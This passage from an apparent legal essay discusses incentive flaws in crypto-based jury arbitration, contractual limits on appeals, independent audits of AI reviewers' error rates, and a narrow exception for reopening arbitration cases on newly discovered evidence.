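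Lehmann objects mainly to how the jurors are paid. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, and those in the minority lose some or all of the digital assets they deposited. This encourages jurors to predict how others will vote. In Lehmann's example, two very perceptive jurors believe a defendant is innocent, but they vote guilty to protect their deposits because they expect ordinary jurors to think him guilty. Doubling the jury would add more people with the same incentive.

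The jurors also can't talk to each other, so a juror who notices the decisive email has no way to point it out. Lehmann compares the system to betting and doubts that countries agreed to enforce its results when they signed the New York Convention. Enforcement matters less if the disputed money is already in a digital account that pays the winner automatically.

Most chains of review end when the loser accepts the award. Parties can also agree in advance which ruling will be final. This is fair between two companies that knew the likely error rate and the price of an appeal, but a clause in a company's standard terms should give consumers at least one affordable appeal to a person.

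An institution can use audits to decide whether a reviewer's decisions should remain final, though an audit can't end a case. Before the service opens, the institution can set a maximum error rate and promise to withdraw an AI reviewer's final authority if an audit finds a higher rate. The auditors should not depend on the vendor or the institution for future appointments, because both benefit from a favorable audit.

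Any of these rules needs a narrow exception for new evidence. Jackson thought that a prisoner should not be able to argue the same question repeatedly on the same evidence, but he allowed a new application based on evidence that had since come to light. An arbitration clause could let the last arbitrator reopen a case within three months if a party produces important evidence that it could not reasonably have found earlier. The parties have to write this into the clause, because an arbitrator normally can't reconsider a final award. In the late-notice dispute, a newly discovered server log showing that the owner had switched off the portal would justify reopening the case, but a third AI system's opinion that the builder should have won would not.
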